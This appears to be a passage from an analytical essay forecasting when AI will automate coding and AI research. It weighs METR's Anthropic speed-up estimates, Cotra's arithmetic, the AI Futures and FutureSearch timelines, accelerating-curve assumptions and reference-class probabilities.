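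Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR says the company made them to keep useful information from competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The published part relies on benchmarks, and leading models score close to the maximum on many of them.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger speed-up of researchers. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and AI has so far mainly sped up the methods. If each normally supplies half the progress, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.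 Improving methods takes researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of research labor, so labor must speed up by the square of the gain. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses gains of 2 to 3 times, which require labor to speed up 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

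The conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure. Starting from METR's low figure of 1.3, with AI's share at about 1.2, the same steps give a labor speed-up of only about 2. The published evidence can't rule out either figure.

### The November forecasts

If AI supplied 80% of METR's 0.9 gain, it alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast sharply in response to that figure. They now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can presumably also do its coding, so the new forecast implies that the Automated Coder will arrive in 2027 or earlier.

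They used several methods, which give these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
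| Extending Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labor speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least convincing because it comes only from the model's most extreme simulations. When a model assigns such a low probability to something that was then observed, its structure may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. The simpler methods avoid that problem, but most rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it, so the five dates do not independently confirm one another, even though they fall within 18 months of each other.

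Other forecasters were less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a twofold speed-up consistent with what the companies had already been saying. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### A longer list of remaining work

FutureSearch expected much longer delays than Lifland and Jurkovic in the April 2025 forecast, which started from an AI that does well on realistic eight-hour coding tasks and added time for each gap left before the superhuman coder. Schwarz of FutureSearch lists the gaps on which the two groups disagreed most:

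| Remaining gap | FutureSearch | AI Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of over 20,000 lines in code of up to 500,000 | 11 months | 3 months |
| Vague descriptions, with no tests supplied | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Low enough cost and high enough speed | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Problems nobody foresaw | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Total | 57.5 months | 18.3 months |

On missing feedback, Schwarz argues that if a project takes people six months, developers will struggle to build an AI that can do it in much less time, because producing training examples or checking results may take that long. Schwarz considers communication among agents the most likely source of unforeseen problems, including deciding who does which part and how to combine the parts.

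The 50% horizon on METR's tasks passed eight hours in February 2026. Counting from then, FutureSearch's total of 57.5 months ends in late 2030 and the AI Futures total ends in August 2027. But both groups measured their totals in months of progress at the 2024 rate. If progress is 1.9 times faster than that, including on the vague work, FutureSearch's total shrinks to 30 months and ends in August 2028.

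Some of FutureSearch's gaps have held up better than others. Large code bases look like less of an obstacle after Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although Lean checked every line. Much of the cost-and-speed gap is irrelevant to the Automated Coder, which doesn't have to work 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Without that gap, FutureSearch's original pace gives a forecast of October 2029. The missing-feedback gap has the most support, since agents inside OpenAI still finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided.

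### Curves that reach infinity

The April 2025 forecast also contained a curve whose dates hardly depend on the evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave roughly 40% weight to a version in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, the total for any number of doublings can't exceed

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon on this curve becomes infinite within 36 months, whatever its present length. Starting from 40 hours, it reaches 2,000 hours, a full working year, after 16 months. If the starting horizon is cut 33-fold to account for real work, that takes 24 months, compared with 38 on the ordinary exponential. If the starting horizon were a billion times shorter than 40 hours, about a seventh of a millisecond, it would take 35 months.

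A curve with this property could still be a fair approximation over a short stretch. Some speeding up is plausible because, as Greenblatt argues, models can repair their own mistakes. But the original version fixed the figure at 10% with no allowance for uncertainty, although few assumptions affected the date more. It also gave little evidence for choosing 10% over any other figure. The recent speed-up may have been a one-off step, as Epoch AI's analysis suggested. Lifland's later version addressed some of these criticisms.

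A forecaster who wants to include acceleration can test the model by giving it an absurd starting value. If the forecast date barely changes, it comes from the shape of the curve and not from the data.

### Weighting the classes

Coding's own trend gives dates from September 2027 to mid-2033, with most between 2028 and 2030. The corrected contest dates run from early 2030 to late 2031. Self-driving suggests a wait of well over ten years, but it deserves a small weight because software mistakes are usually easier to undo than driving mistakes. The figures below are judgments based on these ranges, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

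| Class | Weight | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding's own trend | 60% | 15% | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Programming contests, corrected | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Self-driving | 15% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 9% | 30% | 61% | 85% |

The combined probability that the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2030 is 0.6 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.15 × 5%, or about 61%. The median arrival date is in the spring of 2030. There is about a one in ten chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, and about a one in seven chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2035.

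Changing the weights has a fairly small effect on the median. Using only coding's own trend puts it in spring 2029. Doubling the weight on self-driving, and taking that weight from coding's own trend, moves it to the end of 2030. The late end of the range is more sensitive, with the chance that the event has not happened by the end of 2035 rising to one in four.

These dates, like the trends behind them, assume that companies go as fast as they can. A deliberate slowdown would make all the dates too early.

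### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count one trend twice. For example, dividing the 3.6-month doubling time by Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration puts a one-year horizon 11 months away, but the 3.6 months already includes some of that acceleration, because Anthropic and its competitors built many of the recent models with AI assistance. Dividing the long-run seven months by 1.9 gives 3.7, almost the same as METR's recent figure. The overlap isn't exact, because METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in 2024, when horizons had already begun to double faster. Similarly, horizons, speed-up and revenue all rose when companies scaled up reinforcement learning, so they belong in a single row of the table.

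Another mistake is to choose the class after seeing the date it gives. The calculations above could support almost any date from 2027 to 2066, with a respectable argument for each. Writing down the classes and weights before working out the dates prevents the forecaster from dropping a class because its date looks silly, though it doesn't make the choice right. Forecasters also sometimes compare dates for different events, such as the AI Futures Project's August and November medians.

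Past milestones also give no guidance on the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Chess engines did not design better chess engines, and AlphaGo did none of DeepMind's research. Anthropic estimates that Claude was already leading a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Crossing times from games therefore leave out an effect that could be large. The effect would not necessarily grow without limit, because Cotra's reasoning also implies that AI must contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new pace.

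A forecaster who trusts METR's central estimate can allow for this by raising the probabilities for coding's own trend to, say, 35% by the end of 2027, 65% by 2028, 90% by 2030 and 97% by 2035. The weighted median then becomes earlier, at about August 2029, and the chance by the end of 2027 more than doubles to 21%. The chance by the end of 2035 rises by only about a percentage point, since most of the remaining doubt comes from the self-driving reference class.
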